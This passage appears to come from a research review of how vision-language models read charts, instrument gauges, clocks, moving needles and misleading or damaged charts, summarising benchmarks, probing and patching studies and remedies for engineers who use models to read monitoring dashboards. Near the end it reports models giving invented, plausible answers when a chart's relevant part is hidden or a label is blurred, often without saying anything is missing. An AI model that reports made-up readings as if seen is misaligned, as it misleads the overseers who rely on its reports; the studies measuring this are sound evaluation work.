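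Supplying correct coordinates, however, lowered accuracy on questions about many points. The researchers drew plots with 16 to 128 points and asked whether the correlation was above 0.5, which of two clusters a point belonged to, which type of curve fitted the data, and where the outlier was. Accuracy fell on all four tasks. The models never listed coordinates for these questions on their own. A pattern that is easy to see in a plot may be harder to find in a long list of number pairs. An overseer who wants to know whether a measurement is drifting may therefore gain nothing by pasting the raw numbers into the prompt, at least with a small model that cannot run calculations on them.

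Finally, Tartaglini and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 100,000 examples covering all nine tasks. The models learned the training examples almost perfectly, at 98–99%, but did less well on new ones:

| Model | All nine tasks, before | After | Position of one point, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 54.2% | 77.7% | 63.9% | 91.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 59.4% | 77.9% | 41.9% | 88.0% |
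| InternVL3 | 67.1% | 85.9% | 91.5% | 99.2% |

Training brought InternVL3 to 99% on single positions without any change in design. This is evidence against the researchers' view that the remaining errors suggest fundamental limits in the design of these models.

Other researchers have found the same mismatch between a model's internal information and its answers on images other than charts. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (Yoshida, Kudo et al., 2026) tested whether Qwen3-VL 8B could tell which way an arrow in a diagram pointed. The model was right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, yet probes could recover the direction from its vectors at a rate above chance. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura et al., 2026) studied questions about the colour, material and shape of objects in photographs. It estimates that the model contained the necessary evidence in 84% of LLaVA-1.6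 7B's errors and 70% of Qwen2.5-VL 7B's. These percentages may not hold for charts, because a model needs much less detail to tell red from green than to place a line to within a few pixels.

### Swapping parts of two charts

A probe can show that a model holds some information, but not that the model uses it. Activation patching can test whether it does. Researchers run a model on two charts that differ in one respect, for example a bar that reaches 20 in the first and 25 in the second. They save the internal vectors from the first run, then rerun the model on the second chart, replacing the vectors for one region, such as the top of the bar, with the saved ones. If the answer moves from 25 towards 20, the model was using those vectors to judge the height.

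To measure the effect, let M be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to 20, minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to 25. The share of the original preference that the patch restores is

R = (M_patched − M_second) / (M_first − M_second)

If M is 6 on the first chart, −6 on the second and 3 after patching, R is 9/12, or 0.75. R is 0 if the patch changed nothing and 1 if it fully restored the preference for 20.

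*Inside VLM Chart Reading* applied this method to the two open models that read about 97% of its plain bar charts correctly, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5. Patching only the strip between the old and new tops of a bar gave an average R of 0.78 in Qwen and 0.94 in InternVL. Patching the unchanged body of the bar gave 0.33 and 0.49, although the body was the larger area. The models mainly used the end of the bar, as a careful human reader would.

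Patching also revealed part of the binding step. A language model processes its vectors in a sequence of layers, 28 in Qwen and 36 in InternVL. In the early layers, the researchers could change the answer by patching the legend. By the middle layers this had little effect, but patching the series name in the question changed the answer instead. Patching the legend early restored nearly all of the original preference, with R at 0.97 in Qwen and 0.91 in InternVL. When the researchers then undid the resulting change at the series name a few layers later, R fell to 0.54 and 0.70. Undoing the change at the category name had almost no effect. The models apparently use the legend early to link the series name to the right bars, and then carry this link forward in the words of the question.

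A third experiment tested the conversion step using sets of four charts. For example, two charts might show a bar at 20 and at 25, and the other two would look identical except for doubled axis numbers, so the same bars would mean 40 and 50. The researchers ran the model on the chart showing 20, but inserted the bar vectors from the chart showing 25 and the axis vectors from the chart showing 40. A model that combines height and scale should then answer 50, although neither source chart shows that value. Of the four possible values, InternVL gave the combined one the highest probability in 99.6% of 500 such sets, and Qwen did so in 90.8%. Because the researchers inserted the vectors where the image enters the language model, the language model must have combined height and scale itself.

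These patching experiments all used only charts that both models had read correctly, so they show how a successful reading works but not why a reading fails. The best clue to the failures is that accuracy fell to 72% of pairs for Qwen and 85% for InternVL when the axis numbers doubled and the bars stayed the same. Nearly all the failures were on the doubled axis. Qwen read the original chart correctly and the doubled one incorrectly in 1,516 of 5,932 pairs, and the reverse happened in only two.

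The bars were in the same place in both charts, which suggests an error in converting the bar's position into a value. But answers had to be exact whole numbers, so doubling the axis also doubled the precision required. In Qwen's images, one unit on an axis that originally ended at 60 took up about 16 pixels, and 8 after doubling. Some of Qwen's errors may therefore have come from misplacing the top of the bar by a few pixels. This cannot be the whole explanation, because InternVL did better with smaller images, in which one unit took up 5 pixels before doubling and fewer than 3 after. Qwen probably had particular trouble applying the new scale.

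### Numbers attached to the wrong line

In *TerraArt*, Kawakatsu, Ly and Takasu (November 2026) tested binding with contour plots, on which each line joins points of equal value. In the plots, closed rings surround a point A, and only two of the rings are labelled with a number. The model has to say whether the value at A is higher or lower than the values around it. If the inner labelled ring is at 900 and the outer one is at 890, the values rise towards A, so the answer is "higher".

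Each plot comes in two versions with the same lines and numbers, and every number sits on its own line in both. In the control version, the inner ring's number is close to A. In the conflict version, the outer ring's number is close to A and the inner ring's number is further away, for example on the other side of its ring. A model that takes the number nearest A as the inner ring's value will reverse the order in the conflict version and give the wrong answer.

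| Model | Control version correct | Conflict version correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 75% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 48% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 82% | 21% |
| Gemma-4 31B | 73% | 29% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 70% | 21% |

Guessing would score 50%, so scores of 21% and 29% mean a model was following the nearest number fairly consistently. Two of the researchers answered 108 questions themselves without knowing which version they were seeing and got 107 right.

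Misread digits do not explain the drop. The researchers also asked the open models to write out the two numbers, then looked only at plots where a model had transcribed both correctly in both versions. The drop remained significant in seven of the eight models that could be compared. In general, accuracy rose gradually as the researchers moved the misleading number further from A, whether the number belonged to the next ring or the one beyond it. The models were therefore responding to the number's distance from A, and had not merely slipped onto the adjacent line.

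None of the eleven remedies tested removed the drop in any open model. The remedies included larger images, explicit instructions, worked examples and several tools, one of which returned the correct value of the ring around A. Even on plots where this tool had given Gemma-4 31B the right value, the model answered 71% of the control versions correctly and 48% of the conflict versions.

Cropping the plot to the area around A brought GPT-6.1 Sol to 99% on the conflict version, Claude Fable 5.2 to 93% and Claude Opus 5.5 to 81%. Enlarging the whole plot by the same factor brought Sol only to 81%, so cropping may help partly because it removes the other lines. Fine-tuning on contour plots removed the drop on new contour plots in three of four runs, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to other kinds of figure.

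The researchers also probed three open models. Before the models had processed any text, probes could recover the right answer on conflict plots at most 59% of the time, far below the perfect scores in FUGU. The two results are compatible because an encoder can preserve the position of every mark and number without recording which ones belong together. A FUGU probe needed only the position of one object, whereas the answer on a conflict plot depends on which number belongs to which ring and how the two numbers compare.

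It is unclear how often this error would affect a monitoring dashboard. The same change in placement also lowered accuracy on weather charts, scatter plots with named groups and maps of real terrain. Accuracy also dropped on line charts, the most common monitoring charts, but the drop disappeared when the misleading label was not one of the possible answers, so Kawakatsu and colleagues do not count the line-chart results as evidence. On maps where ordinary plotting software placed the labels automatically, the nearest number belonged to a different line at 78% of the points inside a labelled ring. But when ten open models answered questions about points on such maps, only one was significantly less accurate where this mismatch occurred. All ten scored only between 25% and 62% on these maps, which left little room for a difference to show.

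Legends avoid the problem of misplaced labels, but the model must still bind each legend entry to the right marks. *LegendBench* (2026) found persistent weaknesses in this step. Training models on examples of their weak skills improved both the binding and the reading of values more than training on their strong skills did.

For overseers, the contour results add a condition to the advice to print the latest values on a chart. The model doesn't have to do the conversion when the values are printed, but on a panel with several lines close together, each value should be nearer to its own line than to any other. The same applies to the label on an alarm limit.

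### What may carry over to the strongest models

Probing and patching require access to a model's internal vectors, and the leading companies do not release the weights of their strongest models. The internal evidence therefore comes from open models with at most 31 billion parameters. The charts in these tests were also much cleaner than a crowded dashboard.

The failure in FUGU has largely disappeared. On the same questions about the position of one point, GPT-5 scored 100% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 99.6%, and both models are more than a year old. But all the points in FUGU lie exactly level with labelled ticks. Newer models still misread marks between ticks, and Zhang and colleagues attribute many of these errors to the conversion. They inferred this from the answers alone, and a model that slightly misjudged a mark's position could make some of the same mistakes. Misjudged position is a less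 likely explanation for the bar of 4.99 that eight models read as exactly 4, because it would have scattered their answers around the true value.

The strongest models plausibly also keep the position of a large, isolated mark, since even small encoders do. That doesn't show that they keep the position of a thin line in a screenshot the service has shrunk, because shrinking the image may remove the detail before the encoder receives it.

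The evidence on binding applies most directly to current models, because Kawakatsu and colleagues tested GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Fable 5.2. However, they gave these models only the contour plots, with 140 questions per version, and added the Claude models after seeing the main results. They did not test a Gemini model.

Overseers can use paired charts to check a model whose internal vectors they can't inspect. If an engineer redraws a panel with the same data but a different axis range, the model's reading should stay the same apart from a small loss of precision. A large change suggests an error in converting positions on the chart to values. If the reading changes when the engineer moves only the labels, the model is probably attaching them to the wrong lines.

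## Reading gauges, dials and moving needles

A gauge tests interpolation more directly than most charts do. A pressure gauge, for example, usually has one needle and one scale, so the reader has no legend to match and no neighbouring line to follow by mistake. If the ticks for 60 and 80 are 54 degrees apart and the needle is 13.5 degrees past 60, the needle is a quarter of the way along and the pressure is 65. An old gauge has no data table behind it, so an overseer who doubts a model's reading can check it only against the image.

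### Photographs of instruments

*Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of this skill called MeasureBench. Of its 2,442 questions, 1,272 use real images of 26 types of instrument. The other 1,170 use synthetic images in which the researchers' software varied the reading, scale, lighting and camera position.

The instruments have four readout designs. Dials have one or more pointers. Linear instruments, such as rulers and measuring cylinders, have a straight scale and no pointer. Digital instruments show digits on a screen or on mechanical number wheels. Composite instruments, such as complex water meters, combine designs.

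Annotators gave each real image a range of acceptable values. For a pressure gauge at 64 psi the range was 62 to 66, and for a cylinder holding 245 ml it was 240 to 250, so these answers could be off by 2–3%. For a water meter at 740.1505 cubic metres, the answer could be off by only 0.0001 either way. If a question required a unit, the model had to get that right too.

| Readout design | Real images | Best score, real | Best score, synthetic |
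|---|---|---|---|
| Dial | 711 | 31.5% | 18.3% |
| Linear | 361 | 21.9% | 40.0% |
| Digital | 96 | 80.2% | 75.0% |
| Composite | 104 | 3.8% | 15.0% |
| All | 1,272 | 30.2% | 26.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score in every cell except synthetic digital displays, where Gemini 2.5 Flash did better. On real images, GPT-5 answered 19.8% of the questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.1 answered 14.3%. The models mostly read units correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 96% of the units right on real images, but only 31% of the values.

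The same Gemini model read 80% of the values correctly on PlotChain's engineering plots, where the scoring also allowed for normal human error. Poor photographs don't explain much of the gap, because Lin and colleagues removed images that were blurry, low-resolution or partly hidden. Dials were even harder to read in the synthetic images, but the two sets aren't directly comparable. Clocks, which have several hands, made up about 36% of the synthetic dials and 17% of the real ones, judging by the percentages the researchers report for them.

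Most of the errors the researchers looked at were small slips that had a large effect on the reading. A model placed the pointer one minor tick too far left or right, or miscounted the minor ticks between two labels. Models also got some answers right by luck. Gemini 2.5 Pro read one measuring cylinder correctly only because a second mistake cancelled out its miscount of the subdivisions. On an ammeter showing 20 amps, GPT-5 answered 26, while GPT-5 Mini switched between 18, 20 and 22 before answering 20.

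The models could generally describe the correct procedure. When shown an electricity meter with five small dials, three models correctly explained how to read it but then misread almost every pointer. Step-by-step instructions raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on real images by only 1.6 points and GPT-5's by 0.1. Longer reasoning also made little difference and sometimes lowered the score.

MeasureBench also gives firmer evidence that models snap readings to ticks than the selected examples from biology figures do. The true readings were spread fairly smoothly, but Qwen2.5-VL 7B's answers clustered at multiples of ten. On clocks, models similarly tend to answer 10:10, the time watches usually show in advertisements. Qwen2.5-VL 72B gave this answer for 73% of the real clocks and GPT-5 for 20%, although the researchers had avoided clocks showing 10:10.

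### Training on synthetic instruments

Software can draw any number of gauges with known readings, so Lin and colleagues generated 3,900 images and used them to train Qwen2.5-VL 7B in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the model produced its own answers and was rewarded for correct ones. In supervised fine-tuning, it learned to reproduce the correct answer, with or without a written explanation.

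| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Synthetic images | Real images |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.9% | 14.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.2% | 19.7% |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 29.7% | 12.5% |
| Fine-tuning on explanations and answers | 21.7% | 8.8% |

All three methods improved results on the kind of image the model had trained on, but only reinforcement learning helped with real instruments. It helped most with simple designs, such as dials with a single needle. It also reduced the clustering of answers at multiples of ten and cut the share of 10:10 answers on real clocks from 24% to 3%. These biases therefore seem to come largely from the training data, and a developer can reduce them without redesigning the model.

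### Needles that move

In an inspection, the needle may move while the camera is running. *Lost in Motion* (Fu, Santos-Martín and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can follow such movement on video, using three instruments that measure small distances: a round dial marked in hundredths of a millimetre, a sliding depth gauge marked in millimetres, and a depth gauge with a Vernier scale (a second sliding scale for reading to 0.05 mm).

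A testing machine moved each indicator up, down, or up and then down. The speed ranged from 5 to 100 divisions per second on the dial and the Vernier gauge, and from 0.5 to 10 on the plain depth gauge. The researchers recorded 54 videos, 18 per instrument, with a digital stopwatch in the picture, and gave the models five frames per second. The indicator moved between 0.1 and 20 divisions from one frame to the next.

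To pass, a model needed a normalised average error of no more than 5% and a correlation of at least 0.95 between its readings and the true values. GPT-5.4 Thinking passed on the plain depth gauge when it was steadily opening or closing, and failed under all other conditions. GPT-5.3 Instant, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash failed under every condition. Gemini 3 Flash also failed all ten repeats of one condition, with an average error of 14% and a correlation of 0.61.

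The models' readings often formed a flat line, repeating one value while the needle moved, or a staircase, repeating one value for several frames before jumping to another and repeating that. Fu and colleagues suggest that the models process only a few snapshots of the video and fill in the rest. All four models could read the stopwatch almost perfectly, so it was not the obstacle.

However, motion doesn't explain all the errors. In one video of the dial, all four models read the starting value correctly, but only GPT-5.4 Thinking kept up with the needle. In a video of the plain depth gauge, the models misread the value even before anything moved.

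A flat line is the more dangerous pattern for an overseer because it looks exactly like a stable process. Fu and colleagues recommend software that rejects readings that jump or change faster than the equipment physically can. This would catch many staircases but not flat lines. An overseer could detect a flat line by having the model read the first and last frames separately, as still images, and comparing the two values.

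*Lost in Motion* concludes that these models do not yet qualify as trustworthy instruments under IEEE and ISO standards. The only standard it cites by number is ISO/IEC 25024, a data quality standard that guided the dataset's design, and the researchers chose the pass marks of 5% and 0.95 themselves. The stronger part of its argument is that measurement science requires any instrument to have traceability (an unbroken chain of comparisons back to a reference standard) and a stated uncertainty for each reading. A model that answers "64 psi" provides neither, and a higher test score would not supply them.

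### Clocks as a yardstick

Among dials, clocks have the longest series of comparable results. In September 2025, Alek Safar launched ClockBench, a test of 180 clock faces. The best model at the time was Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives the results for March 2026, and Illingworth's *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (2026) gives those for September.

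| Date | Best model | Clocks read correctly | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 89.1% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 High | 50.6% | 90.1% |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 66.7% | 90.7% |

The *AI Index* gives a different March score, 50.1%, in its highlights. Either way, the best score rose fivefold in a year, and the best model still misread one clock in three. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 are newer than GPT-5.6 Sol and score far higher on Chartography, so they would probably do better on clocks too.

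The best score is a poor guide to other models' accuracy. In March, Gemini 3.1 Pro read 32% of the clocks correctly and Claude Opus 4.6 read 9%. When models got the time wrong, their median error was one to three hours, compared with three minutes for people.

These scores also depend on skills other than needle reading. According to ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, a model must also decide whether the clock shows a possible time and report the date, month and weekday if they appear. A clock has two or three hands on the same scale, so a model can read both positions correctly and still swap the hour and the minute.

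*How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks* (2026), a blog post based on several thousand trials with Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, separates these problems. In the most useful experiment for gauges, a model had to name the letter indicated by a single pointer on a half-circle, with the letters A to S spaced ten degrees apart. The pointer extended all the way to the letters, three quarters of the way, or half of the way.

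| Length of pointer | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the letters | 100% | 94% |
| Three quarters | 51% | 47% |
| Half | 53% | 27% |

The angles were the same in all three versions, so the models had trouble extending a line across a gap. Some of Opus's errors with the shortest pointer were 180 degrees, from one end of the scale to the other.

On clocks with two hands, the models also made binding errors and converting errors. They often swapped hands of similar length, but almost stopped doing so when one hand was red, the other was blue and the prompt said which was which. They still read 7:45 as 8:45, because the hour hand was closer to the 8. When the prompt reminded them that the hour is the last numeral the hour hand has passed, they corrected several such errors, but both models then read 1:15 as 12:15 in all five attempts. Overall, accuracy with the reminder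 went from 86% to 82% for Sonnet and from 76% to 80% for Opus, which is no clear improvement with 50 trials each.

Some current models may be reliable on clean and uniform dials. In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) used two AI readers to check 1,799 generated images, each with three identical clocks, and reports agreement on 96.0% and 97.3% of the dials. But two readers can agree on a wrong answer, especially if both tend to read dials as 10:10.

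### Models built for inspection

Google has trained models for robots, and reading instruments is one of their intended uses. Boston Dynamics' robot Spot walks through industrial plants and photographs gauges, thermometers and sight glasses, the small windows that show the level of a liquid. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, April 2026) reports Google's own results on such instruments. The previous robotics model, ER 1.5, succeeded on 23% of the readings, the general model Gemini 3.0 Flash on 67% and ER 1.6 on 86%. ER 1.6 reached 93% when it could zoom in on the image and run code to work out proportions.

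That is three times Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on MeasureBench, but the two tests are not equivalent. The announcement doesn't state how many images Google's test used or how much error it allowed, and a looser tolerance can raise a score considerably. The comparison within Google's test is more informative, because scores rose from 23% to 86% between two versions of the same series. This shows that models can improve quickly at this task when a developer works on it.

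The next version followed in July. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, say that Google tested it on ten types of instrument, including rulers, liquid thermometers and digital displays, and that it was the most accurate of the models they compared. In continuous video, it found the moment of an event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy, but assigned frames to one of five stages of a task with only 57.4% accuracy. Neither task involves a gauge, but the second, on which it did much worse, resembles following a needle because the model has to judge how far something has moved at each point in time.

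### Gauges on a dashboard

Many dashboards imitate physical gauges, using a needle or a coloured arc to show processor load or disk space. A screenshot of one of these widgets has no glare, tilted camera angle or curved liquid surface, and it rarely includes the combined dials on which models scored close to zero in MeasureBench. A model will therefore probably read a widget more accurately than a photograph of a similar gauge.

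The results on drawn dials apply more directly. An engineer can choose a dial whose needle reaches the labels and, if there are two needles, give each its own colour. Snapping is as much of a risk on dials as on any other scale.

On a small gauge widget, an error of a few pixels can change the reading noticeably. If the needle is 50 pixels long and sweeps 240 degrees, its tip travels about 209 pixels from one end of the scale to the other, so 1% of the scale is about 2 pixels. If the service shrinks the screenshot to half its width, 1% is about 1 pixel. Many widgets avoid the problem by printing the value below the needle.

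The failures with moving needles matter only when a model watches a live screen or a recording, because a screenshot freezes the needle. However, a single screenshot of a gauge can't show whether the load has been at 93% for a minute or a day. To find out, the overseer needs a line chart or the recorded values.

An engineer can set an on-screen gauge to any value, which the owner of an old pressure gauge cannot do. Testing a model on twenty screenshots at known values, including several just above and below the alarm limit, would show how often it misreads which side of the limit the needle is on.

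## Misleading and damaged charts

Most of the charts discussed so far presented their data fairly, and models misread them because they lost a position, converted it wrongly or attached a number to the wrong line. Misleading charts can lead even a reader who sees every mark clearly to a wrong conclusion. Their design pushes errors in one direction, whereas errors on a chart that is merely hard to read tend to go in both.

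Truncated axes are the most familiar example. Suppose a service took 230 milliseconds to respond last week and 250 this week, an increase of about 9%. On an axis that starts at zero, the second bar is 9% taller than the first. If the axis starts at 220, the bars rise 10 and 30 units above the baseline, so the second is three times as tall. For a smaller value a and a larger value b on an axis that starts at c, the ratio of the heights is

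(b − c)/(a − c)

which grows without limit as c approaches a. The tick labels are still correct, so a reader who works out both values gets the right answer, while one who compares heights sees a tripling. Truncation can also be useful. Many dashboards fit the axis to the data automatically, because a drift of 9% is hard to see on an axis that starts at zero.

On an inverted axis, with zero at the top, a rising error rate appears as a falling line. With dual axes, a designer can choose the two scales so that memory use and response time seem to move together. If ticks at 1, 2, 3 and 30 days stand at equal distances, a month of slow growth looks like a sudden jump. A selective time window, such as one that begins just after an outage, is a different problem because even careful reading cannot recover the data it leaves out.

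### Falling for the design

Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations*, measured how much misleading chart designs affect models. They tested 19 models from 2023 and 2024 on questions about 124 ordinary charts and 143 misleading ones, which covered 17 kinds of design flaw. Most of the charts came from tests developed for people, and 42 were real misleading charts on subjects such as COVID-19. The models answered about 50% of the questions correctly on ordinary charts and 26.4% on misleading ones. Random guessing would have scored 25.6%.

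The two sets contained different questions, which could explain part of the drop. But 56 questions came with both an ordinary and a misleading chart of the same data, and on these GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64% to 23% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 63% to 38%. These designs also mislead people, whose average accuracy fell from 80% to 39% on one of the tests and from 89% to 49% on another.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the original 19 models, scored 39.9% on the misleading charts and 71.8% on the ordinary ones. GPT-5 later scored 55.9% and 89.5%. The gap between the two scores stayed about the same, at 32 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 34 for GPT-5. GPT-6 Astra and the Gemini 4 models read ordinary charts better still, but none of the studies of misleading charts described here includes them.

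A model that scores no better than chance may have been misled by the chart rather than guessing. Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) built a larger test, Misleading ChartQA, in *Unmasking Deceptive Visuals*. It has 3,026 multiple-choice questions on 21 kinds of misleading design. Each question includes a trap, the wrong answer that the design suggests. A model choosing at random would pick the trap about 25% of the time. On a sample of 605 questions, GPT-4o picked the trap 38% of the time and the correct answer 35%. The best of the 16 models, InternVL2.5 with 78 billion parameters, picked the trap 32% of the time and the correct answer 48%.

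The pattern was clearest on charts whose axes ran in an unconventional direction, where the models picked the trap answer 67% of the time, the correct answer 24% and any other answer only 9%. They evidently interpreted the shape of the data as if the axis were normal.

### Neutral questions

An overseer usually asks about a chart without suspecting that it misleads. *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models* (Mahbub, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation with 800 pairs of charts. Both charts in a pair show the same data, but one has a single misleading feature. In one pair, the bar charts compare the revenues of Manchester United and Liverpool FC, which differ by about 15%, and one chart exaggerates the gap with a truncated axis. The model rates the difference on a seven-point scale, and the question doesn't mention the axis.

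Let G be the correct point on the scale, O the model's answer for the ordinary chart and M its answer for the misleading one. The deception score is the average over all pairs of

|M − G| − |O − G|

A score of 1 means the misleading feature moved the answers one point further from the truth on average, and 0 means it added no error.

| Model | All eight kinds of design | Inverted axis | Truncated axis |
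|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.42 | 2.19 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 1.97 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.62 | 2.11 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.64 | 2.09 | 0.66 |

Inverted axes had by far the largest effect, though few monitoring charts use them. Truncated axes are much more common, and they added almost no error for the two Gemini models. The score measures only the error a distortion adds, so a model can score low and still read charts inaccurately. Qwen3-VL 2B scored exactly 0 on truncated axes, but so would a model that gave the same answer for every chart.

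### Asking models to look for problems

Models that read charts well may still be poor at recognizing misleading ones. Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs have Visualization Literacy*, found that Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash read ordinary charts better than people do. But all three did poorly at identifying whether and how a chart was misleading, although Claude did best.

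A chart's caption can also mislead. In *When Visuals Aren't the Problem*, Lalai, Shah and colleagues collected 3,015 pairs of charts and captions, many of them from X and Reddit. Some pairs had a misleading chart, some a misleading caption, some both and some neither. The prompt described seven kinds of design error and seven kinds of reasoning error for the models to look for. The researchers scored the models with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of reported errors that are real with the share of real errors that the model reports.

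Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.69 when only the chart was misleading and 0.50 when only the caption was. GPT-5 scored 0.67 and 0.53. A caption can mislead even when the chart is drawn correctly, for example by picking out a brief rise or claiming that one event caused another. A panel title or an engineer's note on a dashboard could mislead in the same way.

Scores also varied greatly between designs. Both models scored 0.89 on dual axes, which are easy to spot because the chart has numbers on both sides. On inverted axes, which misled models most in Mahbub and colleagues' test, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.49 and GPT-5 only 0.15.

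The models also raise many false alarms. Of the 611 pairs with no error, Gemini 3 Pro correctly reported no error for 47% and GPT-5 for 30%. If 5 of 100 dashboard panels were misleading and Gemini 3 Pro flagged all five, it would also flag about 51 of the other 95 at the same false alarm rate. An overseer would then have to check about 56 panels to find the five.

### Remedies

Tonglet and colleagues compared six methods to help three small open models read the misleading charts. For methods that needed a table, the model first extracted one from the chart. A separate language model, Qwen2.5 7B, then answered from the table alone or wrote code to redraw the chart with standard settings.

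| What the model received | Qwen2-VL 7B | Ovis1.6 9B | InternVL2.5 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chart only | 22.4% | 24.5% | 24.5% |
| Chart and a warning naming the flaw | 23.1% | 29.4% | 24.5% |
| Chart and its axis labels as text | 21.7% | 28.0% | 23.8% |
| Chart and extracted table | 28.0% | 21.0% | 25.9% |
| Chart, axis labels and extracted table | 28.0% | 23.8% | 25.2% |
| Extracted table only (answered by Qwen2.5) | 42.0% | 39.9% | 44.1% |
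| Redrawn chart only | 32.2% | 39.2% | 25.9% |

Models scored 15.4 to 19.6 points higher when they answered from the table alone, and up to 14.7 points higher when they answered from a redrawn chart. Both remedies remove the misleading chart. When that chart stayed in the prompt, adding the same table did not significantly improve scores. A warning that named the exact flaw added at most 4.9 points, and an overseer who could write such a warning would already have found the problem.

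On ordinary charts, answering from the table lowered accuracy by up to 8.5 points, because extraction introduced wrong values or lost information. Redrawing these charts caused no significant loss of accuracy.

Both remedies depend on a correct table, and some misleading designs also cause errors in the table. Tonglet and colleagues checked InternVL2.5's tables by hand and found that 81% were correct for charts with truncated axes, where the model only has to line up the top of each bar with the labels. Its tables were correct for 50% of charts with uneven tick intervals, 15% with inverted axes, and none of the eight with dual axes. In one dual-axis chart, it read both lines against the left axis until the final year, when it switched to the right axis.

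Some of the gains were also accidental, because a faulty table with missing values sometimes led to the correct answer that the chart didn't contain enough information. Even a correct table doesn't help with a selective time window, since it leaves out the same period as the chart.

The gains don't automatically carry over to stronger models. With GPT-5 mini, answering from the table lowered accuracy by 9 points on misleading charts and 20 on ordinary ones, probably because Qwen2.5 7B, a much weaker model, still gave the final answer. Redrawing the charts changed GPT-5 mini's results by only about 3 points in either direction.

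Mahbub and colleagues kept the original picture but had the model first write a structured description of the chart, including its data, axis ranges and axis directions. The prompt didn't say that the chart might mislead, but it included an optional field for warnings, which models often used to record an inverted or truncated axis. The deception score fell for eight of the ten models, from 0.50 to 0.26 for GPT-4o and from 0.10 to 0.02 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Tonglet and colleagues got a worse result by adding text to the picture, perhaps because most of the models Mahbub and colleagues tested were newer or larger.

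Recording a flaw did not always prevent a model from misreading the chart. Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes recorded that an axis was inverted but still answered as if it were normal, and its overall score got slightly worse with the description. GPT-4o's score on inverted axes was still 1.35, down from 1.97.

Training can bring larger gains. *Navigating the Mirage* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that inspects enlarged crops of the title, legend and axes without access to the question, so that it can't bias the inspection. Another step extracts the printed text and numbers, and a specially trained model weighs the two results against each other. On a test of misleading charts, this system raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 8B from 45.6% to 74.4%.

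### Blurred and hidden data

Damage makes a chart harder to read without favouring a particular conclusion. For example, a service may compress a screenshot, an engineer may photograph a control-room screen at an angle, or a pop-up window may cover part of a panel.

*CHAOS* (Moured, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied ten kinds of visual damage, such as blur, fading, speckles and obstacles, to charts from an existing test. It used answers from 42 people to set three difficulty levels for each kind. At least 90% of the people could still answer a question about the chart at the easy level, and at least one person could at the hard level.

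| Model | Undamaged | Easy | Middle | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 87.8% | 85.5% | 75.2% | 49.9% |
| GPT-4o | 72.5% | 69.9% | 62.4% | 45.5% |
| ChartAssistant | 79.9% | 48.3% | 38.0% | 24.9% |

The large losses at the hard level are unsurprising, since most people couldn't read those charts either. At the easy level, the two general models lost little, but ChartAssistant, a model specialised in charts, lost 32 points. A good score on clean charts is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will handle a poor screenshot.

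For oversight, it matters more what a model reports when the answer isn't visible. When Moured and colleagues shifted a chart so that the relevant part was out of view, models typically gave a plausible but invented answer, a guess based on the remaining numbers, or a fact from their training. Qwen2.5-VL answered 9% to 15% of the questions correctly from a black image. A model can answer some questions without seeing the chart, such as one about the main cause of death in the United States.

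In *Losing the Plot*, Shin, Sampson and colleagues (2025) covered up to 7% of each chart, choosing the areas that carried the most information, such as axis labels and legends. The models had to find the one false statement about the chart. Accuracy fell from 70% to 60% for GPT-4o, from 76% to 65% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 88% to 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Covering a similar area in the corners lowered accuracy by only 2 to 7 points. The models often answered from what was still visible without mentioning that anything was hidden.

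The models were somewhat more likely to point out blur. With strong defocus blur, GPT-4o commented on the image quality or asked for a clearer picture in 20 of 100 cases. It never did so with strong noise or heavy pixelation, even though these reduced its accuracy to between 55% and 59%.

More recent models differ widely in how often they acknowledge that they can't read a label. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (Oamen, Osei and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models about individual labels that had been blurred in scientific figures. When the rest of the figure gave no way to work out the label, Gemini 3.1 Pro acknowledged the problem in 71% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 8%. GPT-5.2 invented an answer in 96% of cases. For a blurred label that had read "Academic Funding", it answered "Customer Support", a category that wasn't in the chart. The two models described undamaged figures almost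 equally well, so an overseer couldn't have predicted the difference from their scores on that task.

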